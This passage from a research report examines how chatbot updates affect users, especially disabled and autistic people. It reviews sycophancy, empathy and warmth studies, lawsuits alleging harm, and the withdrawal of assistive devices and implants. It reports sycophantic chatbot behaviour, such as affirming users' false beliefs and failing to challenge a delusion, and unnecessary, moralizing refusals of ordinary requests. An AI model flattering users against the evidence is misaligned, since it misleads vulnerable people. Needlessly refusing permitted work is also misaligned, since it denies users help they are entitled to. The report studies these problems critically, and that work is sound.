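But mirroring also misled people. Users reported that ChatGPT went along with speculative self-diagnoses and medical fears, and one user persuaded it to describe itself as "autism-adjacent". Ma and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy.

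Scaffolding also had a drawback. One user came to rely on ChatGPT so heavily that they could not send an email without it, and felt that algorithms were talking to people through them. Ma and colleagues warn that users who hand over their planning to a chatbot may lose the skill, and propose "beneficial friction", such as requiring people to outline a task before the chatbot helps. Social media posts cannot show whether anyone's skills declined. For a person whose main difficulty is getting started, a compulsory outline could block the step they need help with.

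The researchers also propose separating emotional validation from factual confirmation, which looks more promising. A chatbot can acknowledge that someone is frightened while telling them that the evidence doesn't support the fear. A user who relied on the acknowledgment would still get it.

The study gives clearer evidence that some autistic people rely on a chatbot than that they rely on a particular version. None of its seven themes concerns a change of model, although the posts cover the weeks after OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025. Many chatbots, not just one version, are patient and available at any hour. The researchers could not verify who was autistic, and they note that the posts probably come from verbally fluent people who are comfortable with technology. Non-speaking people and those with higher support needs, some of whom may find change hardest, are probably underrepresented.

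Users also differ in the pattern they need. In *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) cite earlier studies in which autistic people preferred less human-like chatbots and robots, while other users may prefer more human-like ones. An update that makes a chatbot warmer, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5 in August 2025, could therefore be unwelcome to some autistic users. Developers may not anticipate this. Rizvi and colleagues interviewed 16 people who build human-like AI, and nearly all had overlooked what their designs might suggest about how people ought to communicate.

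### Feedback style as an access need

Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants about their disabilities. Half of them first described an instruction about how to present something or what they needed for the task, rather than a diagnosis.

One participant has multiple sclerosis and a related anxiety disorder. When they ask ChatGPT for comments on their writing, they mention the disorder and ask it to be constructive and not to criticize. Early on, they asked which jobs would suit their access needs, and ChatGPT in effect told them to get better at handling feedback. They now use it much less, and without an account so that it cannot build a profile of them.

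The researchers conclude that, for some people, an instruction about feedback is as much an access need as an instruction about a screen reader, and that assistants should follow it just as consistently. This conclusion rests mainly on one participant, whose experience is good evidence that such a need exists but doesn't show how common it is.

A chatbot can meet this need without sycophancy. If an essay has a weak ending, the chatbot can say so, or it can say that the essay would be more convincing if the last paragraph answered the question in the first. The writer learns what to fix from either reply. If the chatbot said the ending was fine, it would withhold something the writer needs to know, and a writer who requests constructive feedback isn't asking for that.

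Stating a need does not guarantee that the assistant will act on it. Five participants said that an assistant had ignored a physical limitation they had described. When one of them, who has muscular dystrophy and uses a power wheelchair, mentioned feeling unwell, the assistant suggested getting up and taking a walk.

Seven participants welcomed memory features, which saved them from explaining themselves again. But the assistant also brought up stored facts where they did not belong. The wheelchair user had once mentioned that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. Now, whenever the assistant suggests a glass of water before bed, it adds a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap.

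A need is easier to carry from one model version to the next if someone has written it down as an instruction. But the next version may follow that instruction differently, and people who rely on a pattern cannot always describe it. The people in this study were experienced with technology, and several worked in software or assistive technology. Someone with a memory or language impairment may find it much harder to write such instructions, or to work out why an old one has stopped working.

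### Does heavy use show that dependence is harmful?

If relying on a chatbot makes people worse off, a provider might help them by disrupting the pattern. The best-known evidence for this worry is a trial by Fang and colleagues, run jointly by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. For 28 days, 981 people talked to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice.

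People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier and socialized less with other people. They also scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores.

But the researchers did not randomize how much time people spent with the chatbot. Someone who fell ill or went through a breakup in the second week might have become lonelier and so talked to the chatbot more. Adjusting for starting scores cannot correct for such later events. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Across all groups, loneliness and socializing both fell slightly, which the researchers say could reflect holidays or the time of year.

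The randomized conditions had mixed effects. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent than those who chose their own. People assigned the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than those assigned text, although they spent longer with the chatbot (6.16 minutes a day against 4.35). The loneliness and dependence comparisons adjust for time spent, which the assigned condition affected, so they are less reliable than direct comparisons between randomized groups.

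Few participants could have been dependent users. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the study required, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. After the first week, the mean score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who have organized part of their lives around a chatbot, and it did not test what happens when they lose that chatbot.

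Later trials included a comparison group. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either used a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Its users reported a stronger desire to connect socially on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell in both groups over a semester, but faster in the group that received the AI intervention. That intervention was designed to improve well-being, so the result may not hold for general-purpose chatbots. Neither trial points to harm from regular use, though they didn't test heavy use.

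The evidence on committed users is less reassuring, though it is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) twice surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, which the study attributes to less interaction with other people. However, three of its six well-being questions were about loneliness, social support and belonging. Someone who sees fewer people would probably score lower on those questions whatever else was going on in their life.

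*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) cites a study that linked intensive use to lower well-being, particularly among people without offline support. Chatbots may be worse for isolated people, or people may turn to them because they are isolated and unhappy.

These studies give good reason to worry about some heavy users, but they do not show that dependence causes harm. A better test would recruit people who already use a chatbot heavily, ask a randomly chosen half to cut down, and follow both groups for several months. It would also have to separate users by what they rely on the chatbot for, because giving up an hour of late-night company is very different from giving up the ten minutes of help someone needs to get through their email.

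## What counts as improvement, and for whom

When developers call a new version of a chatbot better, they usually mean that it has better values, makes fewer errors or is less sycophantic. Each of these improvements has to change some of how the chatbot interacts with users, and an update often changes other behavior by accident. When users lose behavior they relied on, it matters whether the change was necessary or accidental, because developers can undo an accidental change and keep the improvement.

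### Fewer errors

To make fewer errors, a model has to give different answers where the old ones were wrong, but its tone, pacing and format can stay the same. For example, a chatbot that used to give the wrong deadline for a tax form can give the right one in the same two friendly sentences.

Developers often change accuracy and style together. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reports that the new model cut hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by 26.8% on questions in fields such as medicine and law when it could search the web. The update also reduced phrases like "Stop. Take a breath.", because the previous model could seem overbearing. Many users were probably glad, but someone who used the chatbot to calm down may have found such phrases helpful. Greater accuracy did not require removing them. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it was working to keep ChatGPT's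 personality more consistent between updates.

Style changes can also appear where nobody asked for them. After OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, a developer complained in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that replies had started to include "Great question!"

### Better values

A model's values affect what it refuses to do and what it puts first when a user's wishes conflict with their welfare. Improving those values therefore necessarily changes some of the limits of the interaction.

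On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. It compared the old and new versions on conversations chosen because its models had handled them badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of replies complying with its policy rose from 50.7% to 97.6% for unhealthy emotional dependence, and from 27.3% to 92.6% for conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Accuracy on a test of short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%, so the update improved the model's values but made it slightly more error-prone.

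Some users were bound to notice this change. If the old version had encouraged a lonely person to rely on it instead of on friends, the new one could not do so under the policy. But it could still greet them the same way and keep its replies the same length.

A model can also explain its limits at more length, or with more moralizing, than it needs to. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 Instant for help with the trajectory of a long-distance arrow, the model began by explaining at length what it could not do. GPT-5.3 Instant asked about the bow and started on the calculation. OpenAI had reduced unnecessary refusals and toned down the moralizing introductions.

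### Less sycophancy

Sycophancy is the hardest case because the agreement a user relies on may be the defect. For example, a user might describe an argument with their partner every evening, and the chatbot might tell them each time that they were right. A less sycophantic version can still talk the argument through with them, if that is what helps. But if they need the chatbot to take their side, the developer cannot preserve that on evenings when they were wrong without also preserving the sycophancy.

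People may not notice when a chatbot's agreement is bad for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives, sycophantic replies made people less inclined to act considerately toward others. Yet participants rated these replies higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

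### Did newer models lose GPT-4o's empathy?

Many users who protested against GPT-4o's retirement said its successors lacked its empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this claim by comparing GPT-4o with two other OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship, each with ten fixed user messages. The researchers ran every scenario five times on each model, producing 2,100 replies. A language model then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six measures, taking the earlier messages into account.

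The table gives the average scores on four of the measures, with standard deviations (a measure of spread) in brackets.

| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 (0.73) | 8.80 (0.81) | 8.83 (0.63) |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 (2.26) | 8.93 (1.64) | 9.20 (1.03) |
| Advice safety | 9.70 (1.05) | 9.39 (1.51) | 9.28 (1.56) |
| Reliability | 8.93 (1.00) | 8.77 (1.03) | 8.67 (0.73) |

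Empathy (p = 0.115), consistency and keeping appropriate boundaries did not differ significantly between the models. Crisis detection improved, but advice safety and reliability got worse. Advice safety measures whether a model avoids harmful advice and leaves clinical matters to professionals, and reliability covers factual accuracy and suitable referrals.

The gaps in some scenarios are much larger than the averages suggest. In one, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes acute distress. GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 on the second and third messages, and it missed the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. In another, a lonely retiree grows dependent on the chatbot, and by the eighth message GPT-4o's score had dropped from 10 to 4 while GPT-5-mini's had barely changed. But when a user asked for help with panic attacks,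 GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini only 7.64.

Keeman and Keeman describe GPT-4o as unpredictable at spotting crises and reliably cautious about advice, and GPT-5-mini as the reverse. This finding only partly reflects within-version variance, because each standard deviation covers 70 conversations across 14 scenarios and so combines differences between scenarios with differences between repeated runs of the same scenario. The self-harm scenario is clearer evidence of within-version variance, because GPT-4o responded very differently to identical messages.

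The study has several weaknesses. The scores came from EmpathyC, a product of the company that the first author founded, and nobody had yet checked them against ratings by human clinicians. Surface features such as an apologetic tone can sway language model judges. Fixed messages make the comparison fair, but real users react to what a chatbot says, and a cold second reply might lead them to end the conversation.

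The study also did not test the change that most protesters experienced. Keeman and Keeman call GPT-5-mini the default for free users, but OpenAI says ChatGPT's default in autumn 2025 was GPT-5 Instant. The paying users who lost GPT-4o in February 2026 had newer and larger models to move to. The researchers also gave every model the same system prompt with an instruction to "be warm", which may have narrowed any difference in warmth.

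Within these limits, the empathy result is fairly precise. If we treat the 70 conversations per model as independent, a rough 95% interval for GPT-5-mini's score minus GPT-4o's is −0.13 to +0.33, so a large loss of empathy as EmpathyC measures it is unlikely. But all three models had a median score of 9 out of 10, which left little room for an especially warm reply to score higher.

The test may also not have measured what users missed. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who said the older model felt "like a friend of my heart", and an English-speaking user who compared its removal to losing a companion. They were describing a relationship built up over time, whereas the test scenarios began with no shared history and ended after ten messages. A model could acknowledge feelings as well as GPT-4o did and still lack the humor, rhythm or familiar phrases that a regular user recognized.

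Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's greater variability produced occasional moments of unusual understanding, which users remembered. Their data offer little support for this. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini's varied more than either. They reply that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini, which may be true but leaves the explanation untested.

A competing measurement, in *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025), is even weaker. The paper reports a warmth score of zero for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and presents this as objective support for users' complaints. But the replies it scored averaged 8 and 45 characters, compared with 1,018 for GPT-4o. Replies that short suggest a fault in the test and contain too little text to judge warmth.

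### Can training separate warmth from sycophancy?

If warmth and sycophancy always rose and fell together, a developer could not remove the sycophancy without making the model colder. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) provide the best-known evidence of a link in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same, then trained five models on the results.

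The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, and to 11.9 points when they said they were sad. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused the decline.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations, and included a version with the original replies unchanged. Models trained on the original replies often declined as much as those trained on the warm ones. Llama's score on a test of common misconceptions, for example, fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either set of replies. They conclude that much of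 the decline comes from training on data that doesn't match the test tasks.

The two findings are compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison only on larger models, which may tolerate retraining better than the small ones Shi and colleagues used. Shi and colleagues also found that tone mattered. When they trained models on data matched to the tests, uniform warmth lowered all three models' scores for honesty under pressure. Models whose tone varied with the task scored higher than the uniformly warm ones every time (0.42 against 0.27 for Llama, and 0.51 against 0.22 for Qwen). The study is weaker evidence on whether warmth increases sycophancy, because the original models already gave the sycophantic answer in more than 93% of cases, which left little room for an increase.

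Other researchers have looked for these traits inside models, representing each trait as a direction in the model's internal activity. Pushing the activity along that direction while the model writes is called steering. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for agreeing with false claims, agreeing with true ones and praising the user. They could change each behavior with little effect on the others. A developer can therefore reduce false agreement without making a model contradict users who are right, but training away the praise may leave the false agreement in place.

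Warmth is harder to separate from sycophancy. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) found that the directions for the two traits overlap in a small, older model. Steering against sycophancy lowered the sycophancy score from 85 to 46, but also lowered warmth from 61.5 to 26.5. When the researchers corrected for the overlap and steered toward warmth at the same time, warmth recovered only to 43, with sycophancy at 51.5.

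Results from recent commercial models are more encouraging. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for a particular answer. An AI judge scored separately whether the model gave way or flattered the user without good reason, and whether it acknowledged the user's feelings and circumstances. For example, if a user believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so, the model must say that the earth is round and respond to the humiliation to pass both tests.

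With an ordinary system prompt, the models failed the sycophancy test in 26% to 64% of conversations. Nearly all of these failures came after the first reply, so people who have long conversations are more likely to encounter them. A prompt that put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy but made many replies cold. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while failures to acknowledge the user properly rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

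A third prompt called for both firmness and proportionate warmth. In the four models that received it, sycophancy fell by roughly half or more, and failures of acknowledgment did not increase. The researchers had tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere, and the accuracy-first prompt reduced sycophancy more. But a developer who tests for both traits can probably remove much of the sycophancy and keep most of the warmth. When an update against flattery makes a chatbot cold, that change is largely accidental.

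### Harms attributed to agreeable replies

The case for removing sycophancy rests partly on reports of serious harm. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, describes a wave of puzzling emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March 2025 from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. The emails came before the sycophantic update that OpenAI reversed in April, so that update cannot explain them.

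Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a man who became convinced during 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT that he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet. After going through hundreds of pages of the conversation, a psychiatrist thought that he showed signs of mania with psychotic symptoms. ChatGPT did not point this out or challenge the delusion, but the case does not show whether he would have become ill without the chatbot.

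The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions eight suits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises. In July 2026, Digitalic's *Sycophancy* reported that a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, would put chatbot sycophancy before a jury. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October. These are allegations, and a court would have to decide what the chatbot did and whether it caused the harm.

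Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder who claims that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. The complaint is reportedly the first to focus on OpenAI's effect on disabled people (So, 2026, *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user’s brush with death*). If the allegation is true, disabled users have a strong interest in less sycophantic models, as well as in predictable ones.

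Newer models seem to handle mental health crises better. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that MIT researchers found a clear improvement in simulated crises, although the new model still responded poorly when people said they felt addicted to chatbots. The improvement is consistent with Keeman and Keeman's results on crisis detection.

### Improvement on average, for each user and by the user's own standards

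An update improves a chatbot on average if its benefits outweigh its harms across all users. It improves the chatbot for each user only if nobody ends up worse off, which is much harder to achieve. If 90 of 100 people gain 2 points on some scale of benefit and the other 10 lose 8, the average still rises by 1 point. Nearly all the results developers publish are averages.

What counts as improvement also depends on who chooses the scale. Keeman and Keeman's scoring penalizes direct advice that strays into clinical territory, but a user who wants practical steps during a panic attack might prefer the lower-scoring model. Someone who often talks about dark thoughts without being in danger may find a model that is alert to signs of danger intrusive, even though that alertness could save another person's life.

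A user's own standards can differ from their reaction in the moment. The people who gave sycophantic replies higher ratings might say, if asked beforehand, that they want a chatbot to tell them when they are wrong. A person with bipolar disorder might decide while well that the chatbot should question any sudden, grand plan, and then resent its questions during a manic episode. A version that stops agreeing with these users is an improvement by the standards they set for themselves.

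Developers could misuse this reasoning to dismiss every complaint as a wish for flattery. A user who says they can't follow the new version's long replies is probably reporting a real loss by their own considered standards. Asking people in advance what they rely on, and why, would help developers distinguish such losses from a wish for flattery.

Some people will still choose agreement after thinking it over. Someone about to go into a job interview may know that the chatbot flatters them and want the encouragement anyway. A less sycophantic version can remind them how thoroughly they have prepared and which of their answers were strong, but it cannot honestly promise that they will get the job. If that promise was what steadied them, a better tone will not replace it.

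## Evidence from assistive technology

Disabled people relied on particular tools long before chatbots existed, and researchers have studied for decades how people lose such tools. Assistive technology includes any device or software that helps a disabled person do something, from a wheelchair to a reminder app. Most of the research concerns abandonment, in which a user stops using a device. By contrast, a provider that retires or changes a chatbot takes away a tool the user may have wanted to keep. Fewer studies cover such withdrawals, and most of those concern medical implants.

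### What abandonment studies measure

In a much-cited survey, *Predictors of Assistive Technology Abandonment*, Phillips and Zhao (1993) asked 227 adults with various disabilities how they had chosen, obtained and used their devices. Respondents had completely abandoned 29.3% of the devices, and mobility aids more often than other kinds. Abandonment was highest in the first year and after five years of use.

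Users were more likely to abandon a device if nobody had considered their opinion when selecting it, if it had been easy to get, if it performed poorly, or if their needs or priorities had changed. People may take less care when choosing a device that is easy to get. If so, we should expect many people to try a free chatbot and drop it, but we could infer little from this about those who stay.

Later figures range from 6% to 78%. The highest, for hearing aids, is from *Assistive Technology Abandonment* (Petrie, Carmien and Lewis, 2018). *From abandonment to adoption* (Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo, 2026) reviews the evidence on tools for people with blindness and low vision. *Predisposition to the Use/Non-Use of Mobility Aids in People with Neurological Impairment* (Jiménez Arberas, Pousada García and Ordoñez Fernández, 2026) reports a survey of 80 people in Spain. Two papers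 on artificial arms and hands, *Perceptions of satisfaction, usability and desirability of the DEKA Arm* and *A national study of Veterans with major upper limb amputation*, summarize earlier research.

| Device | Share abandoned | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Optical aids for low vision, 1980s and 1990s | 17–50% | Barak Ventura and colleagues |
| Magnifiers, filters and similar aids, after three months | 17% | Barak Ventura and colleagues |
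| Mobility aids, people with neurological conditions | 17.5% | Jiménez Arberas and colleagues |
| Body-powered artificial arms | 26% | *DEKA Arm* |
| Myoelectric artificial arms (controlled by muscle signals) | 23% | *DEKA Arm* |
| Myoelectric artificial hands | 39% | *A national study of Veterans* |
| Artificial arms, amputation below the elbow | 6% | *A national study of Veterans* |
| Artificial arms, amputation above the elbow | 57% | *A national study of Veterans* |
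| Hearing aids | up to 78% | Petrie and colleagues |

Some of this variation reflects how much people need the device and how well it works for them. *Factors Impacting the Use or Rejection of Hearing Aids* (Marcos-Alonso, Almeida-Ayerve and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies of 12,696 people and found that they tended to keep using hearing aids if they had more severe hearing loss and needed the aids in daily life.

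A count at three months also misses much of the first-year peak that Phillips and Zhao found, and all of the later one. The 78% for hearing aids is a maximum, which Petrie and colleagues took from works published in 1996 and 1999. Barak Ventura and colleagues call it contemporary, citing a 2005 edition of one of those works.

Researchers also calculate abandonment rates in different ways. Suppose a clinic gives 50 people two magnifiers each, and a year later 30 people have stopped using one of theirs and 5 have stopped using both. A researcher could accurately report the abandonment rate as 40% (40 of the 100 magnifiers), 70% (the 35 people who abandoned at least one) or 10% (the 5 people who abandoned both).

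Technical progress does not reliably lower abandonment rates. According to *Upper limb prostheses*, a 2026 review, advances over the past decade do not seem to have changed the trend much. Engineers have often worked on more complex movement, while users care more about reliability, comfort and ease of use. The evidence is mixed, as the paper on the DEKA Arm cites signs that abandonment has fallen among veterans. Still, a device can improve by its maker's measures without becoming more useful to the person wearing it.

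### Why freezing a tool would not keep it useful

Of the four factors in Phillips and Zhao's survey, changes in users' needs had the strongest association with abandonment, according to Petrie and colleagues. This is one of the main findings of the research, and it is a problem for the argument that providers should preserve old chatbots. Someone making that argument might cite the same research because it shows how often disabled people lose tools meant to help them.

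The paper distinguishes three kinds of change in users' needs. Some are permanent, as when a person's sight slowly gets worse. Others are temporary, such as a stronger tremor in Parkinson's disease that a change of medication can correct. Needs can also fluctuate, for example when someone with dyslexia finds spelling harder at the end of a tiring day. People often give up a device if they cannot easily adjust it to such changes. The paper cites earlier researchers who called it a myth that a person's needs only have to be assessed once.

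A chatbot that always behaved the same way would have this problem. During a depression, a person may want it to suggest one small step at a time, and after recovering they may want a plan for the whole week. A fixed model version can meet some of these changing needs, because the user can ask for something different, but not if it handles the new need badly. For instance, a person who develops an eating disorder may need better judgment about food and weight than the old version has.

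The evidence supports tools that users, or people helping them, can adjust, rather than updates in general. People abandoned devices that didn't change when their needs did, whereas providers update chatbots on their own schedule, whether or not a particular user's needs have changed. The evidence also supports asking users before choosing for them, which providers rarely do when they replace a default model.

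### When giving up a tool is a good sign

Some people stop using a device because they no longer need it or have found something better. Petrie and colleagues give the example of blind people who once carried a device that identified the color of their clothes and now use a phone app. Barak Ventura and colleagues count replacing a device with a different type as abandonment, so their definition includes these people even though they gained from the change.

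Good and bad reasons for giving up a device are often hard to separate. *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke* reports interviews with ten people, nine of whom had used a standing frame in the hospital. None of the nine used one after going home. The reasons included recovery and the frame's cost and size, and one person still needed a frame but could not get one. The interviews don't show how many would have stopped because of recovery alone.

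Jiménez Arberas and colleagues found no significant differences on their questionnaire between the 14 people who had stopped using a mobility aid and the 66 who had not. They nevertheless link stopping to better perceived health, which would fit with people stopping because they had recovered.

*Employment-Related Assistive Technology Needs in Autistic Adults* (Zhou, Richard and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 501 autistic adults in the United States, a group that includes many people who value predictability. Of these adults, 319 regularly used assistive technology such as noise-canceling headphones, reminder apps and voice assistants. When the researchers asked why people had stopped using a tool, 116 answered. Of those, 57 blamed the technology, 42 described personal growth or a wish for independence, and 17 gave answers too unclear to use.

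The 57 people who blamed the technology found it unhelpful, distracting, complicated or uncomfortable. In some cases, updates had made a usable tool less accessible. One person wrote that "the updates made it less user-friendly for my needs". The researchers do not report how many people mentioned updates, so the study shows that updates can lead autistic users to stop using a tool, but not whether this is common.

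The survey could also have missed people who struggled with an update but kept using the tool. Participants came from an online research platform, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than autistic adults in general. They also did not always name the tool they had given up.

Among the 42 who described growth or independence, one had used a tool to practice eye contact and felt they had learned all they could from it. Another now trusted themselves to stay on track without software. Dependence on a tool can end well, but these people chose when to stop, some because they had already learned what they needed. Their experience does not show that a provider can make people independent by taking a tool away.

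### Devices withdrawn from people who still used them

Researchers who study implants also use the word "abandonment", but they usually mean that a company or trial team has abandoned the patient. In this report's terms, many of these cases are withdrawals.

One well-documented case is the Argus II, an implant that gave crude sight to people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic eye disease. Participants in its trial did better with the implant than without it on tests of locating a square and finding their way around, according to *An update on visual prosthesis*. Akodad, Haon and colleagues (2026) report in *Orphan medical devices* that the maker, Second Sight, stopped production in 2019 after poor sales and cut most of its staff in March 2020. Between 300 and 350 people had the implant, and until 2023 they had no assurance of repairs or software updates. Limited support then resumed,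 using leftover external parts.

Science Friday reports that Barbara Campbell had used her vision implant for four years when it beeped and shut down as she changed trains in the New York subway. She could no longer see the patches of light and dark it had let her see. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hundreds of visually impaired patients left stranded by obsolete vision software* describes two other users. Jeroen Perk had to search online forums for parts to fix his broken video processor, and Ross Doerr could not have an MRI scan because of his implant.

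According to Upworthy Science, Doerr mostly stopped using his Argus II, partly because he feared wearing it out and partly because he had come to despise the company. An abandonment survey might count him as having abandoned it, even though he stopped because the maker had withdrawn its support. Published abandonment rates may therefore include some losses that providers caused.

Second Sight dropped the Argus II in favor of a successor, Orion, which stimulates the brain instead of the eye. Orion was still in development when the company stopped supporting the Argus II, so users could not switch to it. Neurotech Reports' *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics* reports that a subsidiary later took over Orion's development.

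The Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *What do you do when your neurological-implant company goes under?* (2022) quotes a feature about two people with an implant for cluster headaches. The device was the first of its kind, and when its maker, ATI, closed, no other implant on the market could treat their condition. One of the two, who had medical training, found a migraine drug that suppressed his headaches, but only at triple the recommended dose.

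Other people lose an implant when a clinical trial ends. Deep brain stimulation sends electrical signals through electrodes in the brain, and can relieve conditions such as Parkinson's disease and, in some trials, severe depression. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026) quotes a former participant in a depression trial: "If this turns off, I get sick again." It also cites evidence that symptoms can return worse than before treatment, which doctors call a rebound effect.

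Participants can face large bills if they want to keep their implants. *The ethics of explantation* describes a depression trial in which people who had improved could keep theirs only if they or a charitable donor paid. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* cites a case in which participants were willing to take out second mortgages.

Some people also feel that they have lost part of themselves. *Brain implants are going obsolete, like old phones. What happens next?* (New Atlas) reports that when the company NeuroVista failed, Rita Leggett's husband offered to buy her experimental brain implant. The company refused because the components were proprietary, and surgeons had to remove the device. *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment* (Okun, Marjenin and colleagues, 2024) quotes a participant in the NeuroVista trial as saying, "They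 took away that part of me", and suggests that such distress may sometimes be proportional to how well the device worked.

Software withdrawals are closer to the chatbot case, but researchers have studied them much less. Barak Ventura and colleagues report that Microsoft discontinued Soundscape, a navigation app for blind people, while keeping another app, Seeing AI, although users strongly supported both. They do not say what happened to the people who had relied on Soundscape. They also note that there is particularly little research on how people come to abandon digital tools for blindness.

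### What the makers owed

Okun and colleagues, a group that included doctors, ethicists, engineers and people with implants, tried to define when a company or trial team has abandoned a patient. By their definition, it has done so if it fails to tell the patient before they consent what support they can expect, fails to provide reasonable support until the end of the device's labeled lifetime, or ignores urgent needs such as an infection.

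Researchers can end an unsuccessful trial without abandoning participants, provided they warned them that the trial might end, told them when it did, and directed them to other treatment. Researchers have abandoned participants who benefit from their devices if the consent process did not cover access after the trial and the researchers make no reasonable effort to help them keep the devices.

The Declaration of Helsinki, an international code of medical research ethics, also calls for sponsors and researchers to plan, before a trial, for access afterwards. Foulkes and colleagues cite a survey of researchers who run implant trials, in which 88% said they had included such a plan in their submission for ethics review and 77% in the consent agreement. Such a plan may offer little, though, because many consent forms tell participants to ask their insurer to cover the device and to pay for it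 themselves if the insurer refuses.

Legal duties are weaker still. In *Abney v. Amgen* (2006), people with Parkinson's disease asked a US appeals court to make Amgen keep supplying an experimental drug after the company ended a trial. The court refused because Amgen was not a party to the consent agreement and had made no clear promise to continue. It also cited doubts about the drug's effectiveness and about its safety, because primates given the drug had developed brain lesions.

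US law does not require makers of devices for rare conditions to keep supplying them once they become unprofitable, according to Akodad and colleagues. The European Union does not require continued supply either. Since January 10, 2025, however, it has required makers of certain medical devices to give at least six months' notice before supply stops if the interruption could cause serious harm, according to the Luxembourg government's *Availability of MD and IVD*. The Malta Medicines Authority's *MD Interruptions* lists regulators, suppliers, health institutions and health professionals among those the maker must inform, but not patients.

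People can consent to a trial that may not help them without understanding what it will be like to lose a device that does. In *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, one developer described the shock and loss of a paralyzed participant who had trained intensively to use a robotic exoskeleton and then had to give it up. Some people think critics expect too much of makers, and another developer in the study called the end of early trials a grey area because participants consent after researchers repeatedly tell them that they may not benefit.

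The philosopher Anders Sandberg, whom BioEdge quotes, makes the more practical objection that a bankrupt company cannot support its implants, even if it is obliged to. He argues that people should learn about this economic risk before they consent. That would help future patients decide whether to get an implant, but it would not fix implants that fail.

### What carries over to chatbots

The abandonment rates do not show how many chatbot users an update would harm. Phillips and Zhao's 29.3% is the share of devices that people had stopped using, for good reasons and bad. It does not measure how people would have fared if they had lost the other 70.7%. Low usage figures, such as the 0.1% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o, have a similar limit, because the remaining users may include people who found no substitute.

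The medical harms of losing an implant do not apply to chatbots either. A chatbot requires no surgery, leaves no defunct hardware in the body and cannot interfere with an MRI scan. Okun and colleagues note that even wearable neurological devices raise fewer of these concerns. People in implant trials also tend to have severe conditions that other treatments have failed to help, which is not true of most chatbot users. We therefore can't assume that losing a familiar model causes an effect similar to rebound.

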